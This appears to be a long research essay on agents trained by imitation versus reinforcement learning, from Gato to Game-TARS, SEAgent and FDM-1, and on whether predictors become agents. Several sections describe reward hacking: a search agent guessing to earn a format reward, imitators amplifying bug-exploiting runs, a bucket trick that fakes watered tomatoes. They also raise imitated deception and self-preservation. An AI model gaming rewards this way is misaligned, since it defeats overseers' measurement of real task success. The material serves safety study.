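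The argument over Gato's transfer was about how much training on other data improves performance on a task, and Game-TARS gives the most useful figures for more distant tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised its Minecraft success rate by 23 percentage points, from 42% to 65%. When the researchers also added data from outside games, consisting of images, questions and answers, and recordings of agents using computers, the rate rose another 7 points to 72%.

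I would not read the 7 points as a general measure of distant transfer, because they come from a single game and the added data mixed several things.

Some of that data, such as the recordings of agents clicking through desktop software, has a lot in common with Minecraft's crafting menus. The model had also learned from images and text before this training began, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more such data, but not the effect of the earlier training.

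The answer also depends on whether the comparison holds the amount of training fixed. ByteDance's didn't, because the company added other data to the Minecraft recordings. This is the right test for someone who has few recordings of a task and wants to know whether other data can make up for the shortage. It doesn't settle the question raised by the critic who proposed the storage drive, which was whether the same budget would do more good if all of it went to relevant tasks. Settling that would require training a model on another 200 billion tokens of Minecraft or similar games.

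Gato's design raised the possibility that learning games, robot control, captioning and conversation would each help with the others, but none of these experiments measured all of those effects. In most of the measured gains, training on language and images improved control, or training on one control task improved a similar one. This line of work has not tested whether learning to control a robot makes a model better at conversation.

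### How the predictions fared

The participant who doubted that anyone would build a Gato 100 times larger has so far been right about published systems, and for roughly the reason given. Developers found other ways to get data, including practice, pooled recordings, video and models already trained on web data. No one has published a Gato with 100 times the weights, data and variety, so the predictions about what such a model could do remain untested.

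The forecasts for "Gato II" are harder to judge because DeepMind never released a model under that name. If RoboCat counts, the forecasts of its size and memory were wrong, since it had as many weights as Gato and the same context window. The forecast of transfer was more accurate, at least among robot tasks. One commenter in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* later concluded that the scaled-up Gato would be Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. That would make the forecast of several hundred billion weights more plausible, but "Gato" would then mean almost any large model that accepts several kinds of data.

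De Freitas's list has held up better than his slogan. Longer memory, new kinds of data and more efficient use of computation all contributed to later systems, and sampling speed is still a problem. Game-TARS also fits his remark about symbols, since it is a large network that writes its own notes in words and plays some games better because of them. But he did not list starting from a model that already understands language and images, which may have been the most important change.

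LeCun was right that predicting the consequences of actions would become a central concern. RoboCat predicts images five steps ahead, and world-action models are designed partly to make such predictions. But these systems are still large networks trained by gradually adjusting their weights, so it is debatable whether they contain the new concepts he asked for or only a better choice of what to predict.

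In *Scaling False Peaks*, the software developer Kevlin Henney (2022) proposed a different standard, based on how quickly people learn. A person can usually play a new game reasonably well after hearing the rules and playing a practice round or two, whereas machine learning needs a great many examples. By that standard, AI has made real progress in games, since Game-TARS could play some new ones from a description of the rules and controls. Robots are further behind. RoboCat needed hundreds of demonstrations for a task that a child could copy after seeing it once.

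Marcus argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite investment of about half a trillion dollars. The robots and game agents can't settle that argument, because their developers changed the data, the starting model and the format of the actions along with the scale. They do show that one of the forecasters was too pessimistic about imitation. That forecaster thought an agent would probably need reinforcement learning to pick up entirely new games as fast as people do, but Game-TARS, which learned from recordings, came close in four browser games when the games waited for it to move.

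## Language and computer-use agents trained on recorded behaviour

An agent that works through text needs much less conversion into tokens than Gato did, because a search query or computer command is already text. If training a model to predict recorded agent behaviour is enough to produce an agent, the effect should therefore be easiest to find in language models.

By 2026, agents trained on recorded behaviour could fix software bugs, search the web and operate desktop programs. Most had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their abilities alone don't show how much they learned from prediction.

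### The usual order of training

Developers typically begin with general pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and code. In a second stage, often called midtraining, they continue next-token training on material closer to the intended work, including recorded tool use. They then fine-tune the model on selected trajectories, which is behaviour cloning. Finally, the model attempts tasks itself and learns from a reward.

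In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested what midtraining adds. Ordinary pretraining data contain almost no records of agents, so the researchers trained a pretrained model on another 100 billion tokens, mostly code and its change history, with a tenth from trajectories in which AI agents used tools. They trained a second copy without the trajectories, then fine-tuned both copies and the original model in the same way.

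They compared the three on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs from open-source projects and automatic tests check the result. The original model fixed 59.7% of the bugs, the copy without trajectories 60.5% and the copy with them 63.5%, so most of the gain came from the trajectories, which were a tenth of the data. But all three models also had 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning aimed at agent tasks, so even the original had done a great deal of imitation. The experiment measures the extra value of adding trajectories before that fine-tuning.

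Singhal and colleagues kept the share of trajectories small because other researchers had found that very long imitation stages can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. The NVIDIA team had seen the same effect in its own training.

### A trajectory as the model sees it

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete training run at Amazon. The coding agent has one tool, which runs a command on a computer and returns the output. The table shows an invented trajectory for such an agent, in the order the model reads it.

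| Part of the sequence | Content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A description of the tool and how to call it | No |
| Task | Make the function "average" return 0 for an empty list | No |
| Reasoning | The first step is to find the function | **Yes** |
| Command | Search all files for "def average" | **Yes** |
| Output | Found in stats.py, line 12 | No |
| Reasoning | An empty list needs its own case before the division | **Yes** |
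| Command | Insert the new case in stats.py and run the tests | **Yes** |
| Output | 12 tests passed | No |
| Answer | The function now returns 0 for an empty list | **Yes** |

As in Gato's training, a mask removes the rows marked "No" from the loss. The model still receives them as input, and it needs the output of its search to choose which file to edit. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) describes the same masked loss for an agent that searches for text and images. Chang and colleagues used 44.5 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, of which 27.0 billion counted toward the loss.

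Because of its mask, Gato was not trained to predict images or sensor readings. A language agent has an advantage here because general pretraining usually has no mask, so the model has already learned to predict a lot of text that computers produce. NVIDIA's midtraining data also included raw system logs and records of programs being built and tested. This earlier training may explain why Singhal and colleagues got worse results when they also trained on the tool outputs in trajectories, whereas JAT improved when it also learned to predict observations.

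### How the reward stage differs

In the reward stage, the model learns from its own attempts, mistakes included, instead of a demonstrator's. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. In its simplest form, attempt i gets the weight

A_i = r_i − average reward of the group.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Copying only the successes, as Gato did by filtering episodes by return, would ignore the failures. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

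### SEAgent and the step after distillation

DeepMind trained specialists by reinforcement learning and then had Gato imitate them. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same for office and professional software, then added another round of reinforcement learning. They started with UI-TARS, an existing 7-billion-weight model that takes screenshots as input and controls the mouse and keyboard, and chose five programs that it used badly.

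SEAgent needs no human demonstrations of these programs. One language model writes practice tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. A second model uses screenshots of a whole attempt to identify which actions helped and which caused failure or repeated steps without progress. Training rewards the agent for actions that match the helpful ones and penalises it for repeating the harmful ones.

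After training a specialist for each program, Sun and colleagues collected 3,500 of the specialists' successful trajectories and fine-tuned a fresh copy of UI-TARS to imitate them. This single model then practised on all five programs. The table shows success rates in per cent on OSWorld, a public test of computer use.

| Model | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
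| UI-TARS at the start | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| One model, direct RL on all five | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| Five separate specialists | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| One model imitating the specialists | 30.4 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| The same model after further RL | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

The single model learned most of the specialists' skill by imitation, but scored 4.3 points below them. Gato's training stopped at this stage, whereas the single model went through another round of reinforcement learning, which added 6.6 points and took it past the specialists on every program. Its score was still less than half the 74.5% that people achieved.

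The final model also scored 3.9 points higher than a model trained directly on all five programs. Sun and colleagues credit the order of training, but the final model also had more practice in total, which may explain some of the advantage.

Their tests on the code editor VS Code compare imitation with reward more cleanly, using the same judge for both. Copying the approved actions raised success from 13.0% to 23.2%, while rewarding them raised it to 34.8%. Adding the penalty for harmful actions let the agent learn from failures too. This raised success to 30.4% with imitation and 37.7% with reward, narrowing the gap from 11.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

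The judge mattered even more. When Sun and colleagues replaced theirs with a general vision-language model that they had not trained for the job, imitation scored 10.1% and reinforcement learning 11.6%, both below the starting score. But about a quarter of the OSWorld attempts that their own judge accepted as successes were failures.

SEAgent's reinforcement learning resembles imitation. The reward for a click depends on whether it lands near the place that the judge approved in an earlier attempt. The agent still learns to match recorded actions, but they come from its own attempts, and the judge chose them for their results.

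### Imitation and reward on the same problems

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using a language model with 7 billion weights that could call a search tool. They trained one copy to imitate an expert trajectory for each of 200 questions. Another copy practised on the same questions and received a reward for right answers.

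The hardest test questions needed two searches, the second depending on the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first identify the director, then search for that person. Zhai and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions and counted how many it answered correctly at least once. The original model answered 77, the model trained by imitation 73 and the model trained with rewards 81. When the two searches did not depend on each other, the figures were 82, 85 and 86.

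These differences are small. On the harder questions, the model trained with rewards solved five that the original model never solved and failed one that the original did solve. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, since the model trained with rewards solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved only one that the reward-trained model missed. However, Zhai and colleagues built the expert trajectories from notes on which paragraphs contained the answer, and recordings of a capable agent at work might have taught the imitator more.

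In larger projects, imitation alone has produced much higher scores, and reinforcement learning has still improved them. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on trajectories from two larger models, and it fixed 64.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.5%. Their imitation data also included useful parts of failed attempts, which Gato's filter would have removed.

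Chang and colleagues scored their model after each stage of training. In one stage, it practised about 2,000 tasks in simulated online services, such as making a playlist of an artist's most popular songs. At the end of each task, a program checked the service's database and gave a reward of 1 if everything was right. This practice raised the model's success rate on a separate test, serving customers of a simulated shop, from 74.0% to 83.8%. A later stage of coding practice raised its SWE-bench score only from 65.6% to 67.8%, and by the end of training the score was back at 65.6%.

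Those figures don't isolate the effect of imitation, because the model had already been through three other reinforcement learning stages, on reasoning, programming and following instructions. The coding stage was also short, since each reward required a run of tens to hundreds of commands. Chang and colleagues conclude from the whole project that imitation builds broad abilities and that the later stages mostly refine them.

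### Learning from screen recordings

Most of the trajectories in these projects came from other AI models. Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, instead used recordings of people at their computers. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the company's FDM-1, which was trained on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen video to predict the next key press or mouse movement.

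The company labelled the video with actions using an inverse dynamics model, as OpenAI had done for Minecraft, and trained that model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors. The model uses later frames as well as earlier ones to infer each action, which helps because copying text leaves no trace on the screen until the person pastes it.

FDM-1 is closer to Gato than the other agents here are. It did not start from a language model, it writes no reasoning before it acts, and its training has no reward stage. It sorts mouse movements into 49 bins in each direction, with finer bins for small movements, as Gato did for sensor readings. Its memory is far longer than Gato's and holds about 1 hour and 40 minutes of video in a million tokens.

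In the company's demonstrations, FDM-1 shaped a gear in 3D design software and found a bug in a mock banking app. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving, it used the arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco. In simpler tests, automatic labels worked better than the contractors' recordings for mouse control but worse for typing, probably because the labelling model made mistakes.

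This is the most direct evidence that predicting human actions can produce an agent without any reward. It is hard to weigh because it consists of demonstrations and the company's own tests, which can't be compared with results from SEAgent or Orchard. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) took a similar approach, extracting about 1.5 million recorded steps from 39,000 tutorial videos. Training a model on these steps before fine-tuning it on human demonstrations improved its results.

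### Whether imitation has a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think imitation will not be enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that a model can become competent at a very wide range of tasks by copying people. But they argue that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that human data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. They argue that an agent that generates its own experience gets better data as it improves.

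"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. It became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument to rewards. If a person scores an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the person underrates. They prefer measured results, such as exam marks for a teaching assistant or the strength of a new material. By this standard, tests that check a bug fix are a good reward, while SEAgent's judge is a doubtful one.

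An agent trained to copy a demonstrator can outperform it by leaving out random mistakes, but there is some evidence that training with reward improves agents further. Peng and colleagues trained a browser agent with 4 billion weights on about 400 trajectories from a teacher with 235 billion weights, then let it practise on 2,200 tasks. The agent ended up substantially better than the teacher, which they attribute to the practice.

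The usual reply is that reinforcement learning gets the credit for what pretraining achieved. According to the essay *The Second Half*, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning successfully for the game Dota and a robotic hand, but never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web. Its agents lacked the general knowledge that language pretraining later supplied. The essay concludes that this prior knowledge may matter more than the learning algorithm or the environment.

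A modest improvement in imitation can greatly increase the share of tasks on which an agent receives any reward. Suppose a task requires 20 correct actions, each chosen from 50 options. An agent that picks at random succeeds about once in 10³⁴ attempts, so it will practically never receive a reward. If imitation has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 1.2% of attempts, and a group of 16 attempts has a 17% chance of containing at least one success. At 90% accuracy per action, that chance rises to 87%.

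Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with three small language models. The models had to apply two operations to a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu trained the models until they could do each operation almost perfectly, then asked them to carry out sequences of two to four operations.

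Before reinforcement learning, none of the three models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. The training changed nothing for two of the models because they never earned a reward. The third improved to 47.6%. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before the training, and those few successes were enough for it to start learning.

Imitation could supply the successes that the failed models lacked. After one of them was trained to copy 100 worked examples of combined operations, it solved 6.4% of the problems on a single try, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the score from 75.1% to 98.8%. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but it lets researchers know exactly which skills a model has before reinforcement learning begins.

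The reply goes too far if it means that reward training only brings out what a model could already do. Qu describes earlier work on mathematics in which the original model, given enough attempts, solved much the same problems as the one trained with rewards. In Qu's own experiment, however, reward training enabled the models to solve many problems they had not solved in 64 attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also reports real gains when practice tasks are slightly too hard for the model, and none when they are already familiar or far out of reach.

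Silver and Sutton concede much of this. In their account, earlier reinforcement learning mastered games but never extended to open-ended problems, and human data provided the breadth it lacked. AlphaProof itself began with human proofs. They disagree with the reply mainly about where the next improvements will come from.

### What came from prediction and what came from reward

Predictive training seems to give these agents most of what they need to act at all, including knowledge of programs, the form of a tool call, and a reasonable guess about what to do next. Orchard reached 64.3% before any reward training of its own, which is hard to explain otherwise. Reward training then makes success more reliable and sometimes extends what the agent can do. It added about 3 points to Orchard's score and far more to that of SEAgent, whose starting model was weak and had no demonstrations of the software.

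I would not credit the score after imitation to prediction alone, though, because some of the trajectories that Chang and colleagues used came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. As with Gato, rewards had already shaped some of the demonstrators, so these experiments show what one more round of reward training adds to a particular model. FDM-1 avoids this problem because it learned from people, but it lacks comparable scores.

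An agent trained with reward can also learn unwanted behaviour that was absent from its demonstrations. In an early version of their search agent's training, Chang and colleagues gave a small extra reward for a final answer in the right format. The agent learned to guess without searching, and they had to remove the extra reward.

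## What Gato implied for the difference between tools and agents

Gato and the language agents that came after it learned much of what they needed in order to act from prediction alone. That was awkward for anyone who had expected a system trained only to predict to remain a tool, answering questions and leaving the decisions to people. The argument against that expectation runs as follows:

1. Next-token prediction is indifferent to what the tokens stand for.
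2. A model that accurately predicts a competent actor's actions can produce competent actions.
3. Once someone connects its output to an environment, such a model acts.
4. So training a system only to predict does not by itself make it a tool.

Gato's loss function does not account for what a token represents. A poor prediction of a caption's next word adds as much to the loss as an equally poor prediction of the next button press. The exception is images and sensor readings, which DeepMind masked out.

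It is less certain that a model that can predict actions can also complete a task by producing them. Small errors can build up, and a model that infers its task from its own earlier actions can settle on the wrong one. Gato still did reasonably well on most of its training tasks, so the premise is roughly true in situations close to those in the recordings.

Gato's network could be considered a tool, since only the program around it acts. A participant in a later online discussion made a similar point about a calculator inside a larger machine that pursues some goal, saying that the calculator is still a tool although the whole machine is not. Gato's network fits that description, but the control loop is a short, ordinary program that anyone who has the network can supply.

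The distinction between tools and agents still holds, but it depends on how people use a model and can't be determined from the training objective alone. If DeepMind had displayed Gato's button presses to a human player as suggestions, the same weights would have been a tool in Karnofsky's sense. This does not imply that every predictor is an agent or that Gato had goals.

### Predicting the author of a text

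The idea is older than Gato. A LessWrong post about the Decision Transformer already had "Tool AIs are Secret Agent AIs" in its title. Seven months after Gato, Andreas (2022) developed a version for text in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Most text has an author whose beliefs and aims affect what they write next. Andreas argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of those beliefs and aims, and that these representations influence what the models write.

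Andreas illustrated this with a toy experiment. He invented an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by one author, whose type was not labeled. A small network trained on 10,000 articles generated new ones that matched the three types 31%, 33% and 36% of the time. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote like that type 89% of the time.

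Andreas concludes that this network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. But it can act like one when it has the right internal state.

Researchers have found some evidence of the same thing in larger models. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. Researchers could control the tone of the reviews it generated by fixing that unit's value. In a test of common misconceptions, a language model gave true answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%.

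Gato's recordings resemble the encyclopedia in that they came from about 300 demonstrators with different aims, and no label identified which one had produced a given sequence. The prompt indicated which demonstrator to imitate, much like the starting state in the toy experiment. Andreas cautions that the experiments covered only narrow aspects of belief and desire, and that the language models of 2022 lacked the long-term memory and planning that robust autonomous decisions require.

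### Whether Gato is an agent

By the loosest definition, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and outputs actions. Gato meets this definition whenever its control loop is running, but so do a thermostat and a program that presses buttons at random.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is more demanding. It treats a system as an agent if the most useful way to understand its behaviour is as an attempt to reach a goal. The description "Gato is trying to put the red block on the blue one" usefully predicts that the arm will move towards the red block wherever the block lies. But "Gato does what its demonstrator would have done" predicts the same movements, and should sometimes predict better. If DeepMind changed a game so that hitting a brick lost points, Gato would presumably go on hitting bricks, because it receives no reward signal.

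This idea can be formalized by measuring how much assuming a goal shortens the description of a system's behavior. In a game with 18 possible actions, listing 1,000 actions takes about 4,170 bits. If an observer can predict the right action 80% of the time by assuming that the system is trying to get a high score, about 1,540 bits are enough. Gato might look like an agent by this measure, but assuming that it copies an expert could shorten the list at least as much.

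In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that such a measure depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as if it were trying to. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it had some way of learning this. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

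Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The chance of reaching the cheese is

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice will now head left to slide right.

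The equivalent test for Gato would be to swap the left and right buttons in a game it knows. It would probably keep pressing the old buttons and lose. Its training recordings never showed swapped buttons, and in early tests a demonstration in the prompt did not significantly improve its performance in new environments. Gato might cope better with a changed body, because some of its training data came from simulated bodies with altered shapes and physics, but it would still be reproducing adjustments its demonstrators had made.

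Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy no longer adapts once training stops, so in general it is not an agent by their definition. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects in the training environment.

Gato is a step further from agency than a policy that learns by trial and error. If a game's controls changed, retraining Gato on the old recordings would not help, because they would still show the old controls. DeepMind would first have to retrain the agents that made the recordings. Any adaptation in Gato's behaviour came from those agents' trial and error, because Gato was only trained to copy the results.

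Some later systems do better on this test. Game-TARS, which learned to press whichever keys the prompt specified, can change its actions when a user tells it that their effects have changed.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the definition because whether something counts as an agent can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. The formal method separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanisms" that determine how those variables behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. It does not specify what makes something a mechanism. For a problem with the same causal structure as the mouse example, the method finds an agent if the diagram includes mechanisms and none if it leaves them out. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that the result depends on the choice of variables. This is a serious problem for detecting agents automatically, but less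 so for Gato, where a researcher could swap the buttons and see what happens.

Sourbut saw no evidence that the Gato models were generalists "or agents, in a strict sense, for that matter", though he did not define the strict sense. He doubted that any of the networks contained a general core for strategy or planning, and he had the impression that most of the paper's authors agreed. On the evidence DeepMind published, he was probably right.

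The argument that a model trained to predict can become an agent needs only the loosest definition of "agent", though. A robot arm that copies a harmful movement does as much damage as one that makes the same movement in pursuit of a goal. Stricter definitions matter for a different danger, that a system will find new ways around obstacles people put in its path. Gato showed little sign of being able to do that.

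### One general model or many services

Gato's results were also relevant to Drexler's expectation that AI would consist of many limited services. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum explainer took the weak transfer between Gato's tasks as a slight reason to expect separate services, and so to worry a little less about catastrophe. If learning to write captions does not help a robot, developers have less to gain from putting everything into one model. The commenter still thought a single general system was much more likely.

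Gwern, who expected transfer to improve with size, drew the opposite conclusion, that Gato was strong evidence for general systems. Gwern argued that Adept, a startup planning to train very large transformers on every kind of software use, would hardly give up because a model about a hundredth of the planned size, trained on much less varied data, had shown ambiguous transfer. Gwern added that most niches are too small to justify building a special agent, but a general model that learned new tasks almost instantly could serve them all.

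The reader accepted that large pretrained models would win, because they can learn a task from a few examples, but thought the paper did not settle how much training on one task helped with the others. That doubt was reasonable, because Gwern's point about niches depends on a general model needing little data for each new task, and there was little evidence that Gato could do this outside robot stacking. Many developers now start from one broadly trained model and then specialise it for robot arms, games or office software.

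The exchange also confused the number of networks with whether their jobs are limited. Drexler defines a service by its limited job, regardless of how many networks provide the services. Gato was one network, but most of its jobs were limited, such as a 20-second attempt to stack two blocks. A company could also train a narrow network and set it to pursue a single open-ended goal. Transfer between tasks affects how many models companies will find worth training, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those models will have limited jobs, which was the part of Drexler's view that mattered most for safety.

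A single network creates a practical problem that separate services would avoid. As the explainer pointed out, American agencies mostly regulate AI by sector, such as health care or hiring, so it may be unclear which agency is responsible for a model that works in all of them.

### What a copied policy inherits

Reed and colleagues wrote that the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents were underdeveloped and needed more research before anyone deployed such agents. They warned that people might see a system with a robot body as human and trust it too much when it malfunctioned, and that skills such as fighting, learned from an arcade game, might carry over into the wrong setting. They expected very capable AI to be harder to make safe if it operated many bodies, and suggested extending to agents some of the methods for aligning language models with human values.

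The fighting example seems unlikely for Gato, since pretraining did not even help a smaller version learn the Atari game Boxing. Self-delusion could more plausibly cause similar harm, because a model that has mistaken its task will perform a familiar behaviour where it doesn't belong, and this requires no transfer of skill.

Imitation also offers some protection, because a copied policy tends to stay close to what its demonstrators did. Sam Marks illustrates this with cat pictures in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. Adjusting an image to maximise a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while a model trained to generate images like those in its training data produces a normal cat. Marks suggests that optimising the world for some score would likewise make it very strange, and that an imitator would be more likely to produce a normal world.

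Training offline also prevents the system from doing damage by experimenting. Human demonstrations also reflect preferences that nobody thought to put into the reward. If the people in the recordings never knock over a vase, a good imitator probably won't either, even if the reward doesn't include a penalty for it.

That last advantage mostly does not apply to Gato. Nearly all its control data came from other programs, many of which had learned to maximise the kind of score that leaves out the vases. If one of those programs had found a bug that gave unlimited points, the return filter would have kept those episodes for their high scores, and Gato would have learned to copy them.

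### Asking for more than typical behaviour

The protection weakens when a user wants better results than the demonstrators usually achieved. Marks describes several ways to ask for them. A user can request a fixed return that would be good enough, or the return at some percentile of the recordings. A more aggressive method, similar to the one Lee and colleagues used for their 41 Atari games, favours every run according to its return:

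p(run) ∝ p₀(run) × exp(β × return).

Here p₀ is the probability of the run under plain imitation, and β sets how strongly the model favours high returns.

Suppose ordinary runs score anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and one run in 10,000 exploits a bug to score 30. Requesting a score of 8 or the 95th percentile (about 9.5) leads to ordinary play, but under the exponential rule with β = 0.5, the model exploits the bug in about 92% of its runs.

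Marks points out that the exponential rule is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. If chance plays no part, it gives the policy that maximises

average return − (1/β) × KL(p, p₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the recordings. With β at zero the model simply imitates, and as β grows it approaches a pure maximiser. This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between a predictor and a system that pursues reward, since one setting leads gradually from the first to the second.

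Changing the requested return can reverse a model's apparent goal. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, researchers trained a one-layer Decision Transformer on a small grid where a player had to reach a green square without hitting moving obstacles. When they requested a return of 0.9, the model went to the square. At 0 it avoided both the square and the obstacles, and at −1 it avoided only the square. They traced part of this behaviour to individual attention heads. With one head disabled, the model could enter the square despite a request for −1, and with another disabled, it could hit an obstacle despite a request for 0.9.

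That model could perform poorly when asked to because its training data included recordings of an agent's early failures. Gato's main training did not include returns as an input, so users could not control its performance in this way.

### Training an imitator on its own runs

Marks's essay is mainly about a system that learns from human recordings, then acts, and then adds its own runs to the training data. This can let it outperform its demonstrators, but it also changes what counts as normal. Marks warns that if such a system runs for long enough, it could come to treat deception or the exploitation of a faulty score as both normal and highly rewarded.

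An invented example shows how the change might happen. At first, one run in 10,000 exploits a bug, and such runs always rank in the better half of the data. In each round, the model learns to copy the better half and generates a completely new set of runs, so the share that exploits the bug doubles. That share is only about 1.3% after seven rounds, but it reaches 41% after twelve and 82% after thirteen.

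Marks hopes that bad behaviour will appear slowly enough for people to notice it and respond. The example offers some support, because the exploit is visible but rare for several rounds. It also shows how little time may remain after that. Marks suggests, among other things, keeping a fixed share of the original human data in every round. If half of the data always comes from the original recordings, only about 0.14% of the model's own runs exploit the bug in the thirteenth round. However, a useful new strategy would spread just as slowly.

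Douglas and colleagues' experiments make this trade-off harder. They reduced self-delusion and made the model's play more coherent by training it on its own runs, so the same step that makes an imitator more competent also makes it follow the demonstrators less closely. A participant in another online discussion described the change as a loss of variety. Offline training mainly rewards a model for covering everything its data might contain. Reinforcing the model's own samples gives up some of that coverage for quality and makes its behaviour more goal-directed.

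Marks presents all this as suggestive. An imitator may behave unpredictably when its inputs are unlike the recordings, and a network that imitates well could still have developed a hidden goal of its own. Marks therefore proposes comparing imitators with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in simple grid worlds. In one, an agent that should water tomatoes can instead put a bucket on its head, so that every tomato appears watered. The test would measure how soon each kind of agent discovers this trick and how quickly it comes to dominate the agent's behavior.

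### Predictors designed not to act

If a predictor can become an agent so easily, developers who want a tool have to deliberately design one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a dozen colleagues make the most detailed recent proposal for doing so. They cite Gato as part of a turn towards generalist agents and argue for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

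They do not consider imitation safe enough. People are agents, so a model that imitates them may also imitate their deception or their desire for self-preservation. Imitation also would not keep a system at the human level, because one model can combine the knowledge of many people, work faster than any of them and run in many copies at once.

A Scientist AI would also make predictions, but about what is true rather than what a person would say. If the training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", a language model learns that people write such things. A Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote the sentence as the observation, and would estimate separately whether the sentence is true.

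The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose there are two theories about a new chemical. One is 70% likely to be true and implies a 1% chance of serious harm. The other is 30% likely and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1%.

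Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the outputs to probabilities, and remove the goals. The training objective would not depend on what happens after the system answers, so training would not reward it for influencing events. Each question would have a single correct probability, so the system could not choose a more convenient one. It would keep no memory between questions. If asked who will win an election, it could forecast the result in an imagined world where it has no influence, which would remove any reason to favor self-fulfilling forecasts.

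Gato shows that training a model offline is not enough to keep it from acting as an agent. DeepMind trained Gato offline, so nothing that happened after its predictions affected the training. It could still act because it predicted actions, and a control loop carried them out and fed the results back to it.

Bengio and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, such as a classifier trained with double weight on one category. Gato's loss had no such weighting, but the return filter discarded low-scoring episodes before training began. By their criterion, this arguably gave Gato a mild preference for high scores.

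A loop like Gato's could undo much of the Scientist AI's design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answers and feed back the observations. Another short program could list twenty possible actions, ask the Scientist AI how likely each is to achieve the goal, and take the most likely one. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the program and the Scientist AI together would be more of an agent than Gato was, because if someone swapped what two buttons did and the system's data reflected the change, the program would press the other button.

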